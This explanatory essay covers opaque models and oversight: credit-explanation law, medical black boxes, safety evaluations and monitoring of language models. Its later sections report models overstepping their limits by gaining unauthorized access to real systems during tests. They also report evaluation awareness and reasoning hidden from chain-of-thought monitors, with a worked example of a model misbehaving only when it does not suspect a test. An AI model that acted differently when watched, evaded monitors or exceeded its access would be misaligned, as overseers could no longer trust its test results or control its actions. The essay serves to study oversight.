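Each form of opacity needs a different remedy. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends education and independent experts when people lack the expertise to understand a system, and readable models, even less accurate ones, when the system is too complex. Secrecy is harder to get rid of because companies and governments benefit from it.

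Legal writers sometimes use other terms. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) follows Simon Chesterman, who uses "complexity opacity" for systems that experts can still explain and "natural opacity" for deep learning. Chesterman counts even a complex decision tree as transparent. That is true in principle, but *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a person may understand every part of a system and still find it infeasible to work through them all.

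Training can be opaque too. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term *learning opacity* for the difficulty of understanding how a network learned what it did. This matters after an accident, when investigators want to know which part of the training to change.

Overseers also have to ask who chose the opaque model. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that the organization making the decisions usually picks the algorithm, and that a model nobody can explain may help it avoid blame. Such a model is often only slightly more accurate than a simpler one, and even an organization that can't explain its model can often disclose something useful. A lender that says its model is too complex to explain may therefore be withholding information, and a regulator should ask how much less accurate a simpler model would be.

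### What a record of results can justify

Good results can justify trust in a system that nobody understands. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a deep learning system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. An earlier version won a regular contest in which biologists compare their prediction methods. AlphaFold 2 has since predicted more than 200 million structures, and a large share of the predictions that researchers have compared with data were highly accurate. Beisbart thinks this record justifies believing that AlphaFold 2's next prediction will be true or very close to the truth.

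This is Breiman's criterion, and it works well here because the next protein is usually similar to the ones researchers have checked. But the record doesn't show why a particular prediction was wrong or how to prevent another error. People who oversee lenders and hospitals often ask such questions. A rejected applicant wants to know the reason for one decision, and a bank examiner wants to know whether a score will stay accurate in a recession that isn't in the data.

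### Legal duties to explain a credit decision

Lenders had to explain their models long before deep learning. In his comment on Breiman, Hoadley wrote that the company Fair, Isaac sometimes couldn't use a scorecard "until the lawyers and regulators approve", which required "super interpretability". Its more sophisticated products split customers into 10 to 20 groups and drew on up to 100 characteristics, but each customer's score still came from a single table of points.

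In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected credit applicant to the specific reasons for the rejection. Under the official commentary on the act's main regulation, the lender must name factors it actually considered but need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

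One method in the commentary is to compare the applicant's points on each characteristic with the average for applicants who just passed, and to report the largest shortfalls. For an invented applicant, the comparison might look like this:

| Characteristic | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent late payments | 5 | 33 | −28 |
| Card balances | 12 | 31 | −19 |
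| Length of credit history | 20 | 27 | −7 |
| Time in current job | 38 | 34 | +4 |
| Total | 75 | 125 | −50 |

The lender would report late payments and card balances. The method is exact for a scorecard because the point differences add up to the difference in total score. A neural network has no separate points to compare, so its user has to estimate each factor's contribution with an attribution method, and these estimates can be misleading.

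The European Union's top court took a different approach in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit inadequate. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. It suggested that a firm might meet it by telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

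A firm can answer the court's question without understanding its model. It can change one entry in the customer's file, run the model again and see whether the decision changes, much as Breiman changed a model's inputs to learn from its outputs. But the answer holds only for that model. An equally accurate model might have approved the customer's original file, and the firm may have retrained its model by the time she reapplies.

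The EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The rules on such systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit.

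All these rights concern how the lender reached its decision. A lender doesn't have to show that late payments cause default, or that its reasons are good. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgment, from a justification, which shows that the judgment was good. One of the best reasons to demand an explanation is that an honest one may reveal that the decision had no justification.

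Bank supervisors have asked for both test results and inspection. In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. They told banks to compare forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that the developers had not used, which is Breiman's test with later cases. They also told them to assess each model's "conceptual soundness", or whether its design and assumptions make sense, and to keep monitoring it in use. Nobody can judge conceptual soundness from a test score, and for large neural networks it is hard to judge at all. Some bankers are trying newer tools. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) present two analysts at Barclays who monitor AI with mechanistic interpretability.

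### Unexplained drugs and a black-box surgeon

In medicine, some people think good results should be enough. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. As Hatherley and colleagues recount, he pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes moods.

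London also thought that medical explanations have a worse record than tests of whether treatments work. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. Engineers can trust the theory behind a bridge because they know nearly all the relevant causes, which doctors usually don't. London concluded that choosing a simpler but less accurate model harms patients, and he called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for the lost accuracy.

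Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, posed a similar case in 2020. He asked people to imagine having cancer and choosing between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate, then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

Most people would presumably say no, and some evidence suggests that patients think this way. Members of a citizens' jury were less inclined to favor interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other fields. But both arguments rely on assumptions that are easy to miss.

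Drug regulators ask for randomized trials, not anything like a test set. Chance decides who gets the drug, so the trial measures what happens when doctors give it. A model's accuracy on old records doesn't measure what happens when doctors act on its predictions, as the pneumonia researchers in Pittsburgh realized. London's comparison therefore supports using an opaque model after a trial of its use, but not after a good test score alone.

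Hinton's cure rates raise the same problem. Suppose the AI surgeon and the human surgeon would each cure 95% of patients with early cancer and 65% of patients with late cancer. If five-sixths of the AI's patients have early cancer, its cure rate is 90%. If only half of the human's patients do, the human's rate is 80%. The two surgeons are equally good, and the ten-point difference comes entirely from their mix of patients. A randomized trial would show this without anyone inspecting how the AI works.

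A more accurate model may also fail to help patients because doctors don't follow it. Hatherley and colleagues emphasize that good predictions improve health only through what doctors and patients do with them. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in a share h of cases and a system in a share a, and the doctor follows the system in a share s of the cases where they disagree, no matter which of them is right. The final decision is then right in a share

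$$h + s\,(a-h)$$

A doctor who is right 80% of the time and follows a 90% accurate black box in half of their disagreements will be right 85% of the time. The same doctor will be right 87.2% of the time with a readable system that is only 88% accurate, if the doctor follows it in 90% of disagreements. These numbers are invented, and the black box could easily do better if doctors came to trust its record. Researchers have to test the doctor and the system together to find out which system helps more.

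Accuracy may not be what a doctor most wants. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas of an image. They would examine those areas themselves, so they didn't need the system to be very accurate.

Hinton also limited the choice to two surgeons. Rudin would ask whether someone could build a readable system with a cure rate close to 90%. Such a system is plausible for predictions from ordinary medical records, but much less so for reading scans.

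Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with drugs is a strong argument against avoiding opaque systems altogether, but think doctors may still have good reasons to prefer readable ones. Hinton asked only about a ban, so the two positions are compatible. For a system with one well-defined medical job, a randomized trial followed by monitoring seems a sufficient reason to allow it. But developers can change a model with every update, while a pill's ingredients stay the same after its trial, so each substantial change to a model calls for new evidence.

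### Safety evaluations as test sets

Unlike a drug, which regulators approve for particular illnesses, a general-purpose language model has no set list of uses. People now also let these models act as *agents*, which run programs and use the internet on their own. Before a model's release, developers and government testers put it in situations where it could do harm and count how often it does. Such a *safety evaluation* is a test set, and its results carry over to ordinary use only if the test situations resemble it.

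Even then, a clean record proves less than people might expect. If a model misbehaves in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent tests all go well is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a system fails in 0.1% of uses, the chance that it passes 3,000 independent, randomly drawn tests without a failure is about 5%. So 3,000 such tests without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. Testers also can't draw their cases at random from all future uses, so they have to imagine what might go wrong.

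Language models add a difficulty that Breiman's decision trees didn't have, because they can pick up signs that a situation is artificial and respond differently. The chlorine tree applied the same questions to every compound, whether or not it was in the test set. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests the most capable language models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

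A model can consider this possibility without changing what it does, so the figure doesn't show that the test results were wrong. But testers can no longer assume that the model would behave the same way in use.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation cases, it will misbehave in 0.04% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real uses, it will misbehave in 0.9% of them, more than 20 times as often. A thousand tests would probably reveal no misbehavior, even though the model would misbehave about 9,000 times in a million real uses.

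| | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|
| Tests that the model treats like real use | about 330 |
| Tests that the model suspects 96% of the time | about 7,500 |

Larger test sets help in this example only because the model sometimes fails to detect that it is being tested. If it detected every test, no number of tests would reveal the problem. More realistic tests would help, but they become harder to write as models get better at detecting artificial situations.

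Testing a model can also have effects outside the test. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an outside company's test environment had mistakenly given them internet access. The models were deliberately running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. In August, UK AISI reported a separate incident in which a model that had deliberately been given internet access took unauthorized actions. Breiman could run 5,000 compounds through his tree without affecting anyone, but an agent can do damage during a test if the testers don't contain it.

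### Watching a model in use

Tests before release may not resemble actual use, so overseers also watch models after release. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell from the available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Often a second language model monitors an agent by reading its actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. If something looks dangerous, the monitor can block the action or alert a person.

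This method depends on the agent writing down the reasoning that matters. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from UK AISI's tests that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A monitor that reads only a model's text will miss more as models do more of their work internally.

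Interpretability researchers hope to fill the gap by reading a model's activations directly. In one method, from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one copy of a language model turns a list of activations, h, into a description in ordinary words. A second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the list. The researchers train the pair to make the rebuilt version, ĥ, as close as possible to the original, which amounts to reducing an error such as

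$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$$

If the second copy can rebuild the activations from the description, the description must contain much of the information in them. When the researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. This helps overseers identify test results that may not carry over to real use.

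The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly require the descriptions to be true or readable, so a description might contain a false detail that happens to help the second copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model trained to misbehave, and these agents did better than agents without it.

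Such results are encouraging, but they don't fully explain how the model works. Lindsey reports that a complete explanation has been hard to get, while translating activations into text is progressing well. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

A monitor is a predictor, so overseers have to judge it partly by its error rates. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise 10,089 alarms, of which only 90 will be real. If the overseers have time to check only 5,000 alarms and pick them at random, they will find about 45 of the 100 harmful actions.

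To estimate those error rates, researchers need examples of misbehavior, and they often have to create them by training a model to misbehave. A monitor that catches this deliberately trained misbehavior may miss the kind that arises by accident. Developers could also spoil a monitor by retraining a model until the monitor stops flagging it, just as they would spoil a test sample by using it to tune the model. The model may have learned only to avoid being flagged.

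Inspection can still help overseers choose new tests in a way that a larger test set can't. If a model behaves well in a test, a second clean result adds only a little information. If inspection provides evidence that the model had recognized the situation as a test, or had relied on a particular clue, overseers know which new tests to run. Lindsey also wants to use these tools to investigate incidents, where the question is often what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

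### What the discussants foresaw in 2001

Several of these problems would have been familiar in 2001. Hoadley and Cox both warned about changed conditions, but they meant changes outside the model. Nobody in the discussion considered that a model might behave differently because someone was testing it.

Breiman and those who replied to him also said little about overseers. Breiman wanted information about nature, and he assumed that the analyst wanted to know how accurate a model really was. Hoadley did discuss lawyers and regulators, who had to decide whether to allow someone else's model. Efron warned that complicated methods are harder to criticize than simple ones. He was thinking of researchers, but his warning comes close to the problem of a company that prefers not to explain itself.
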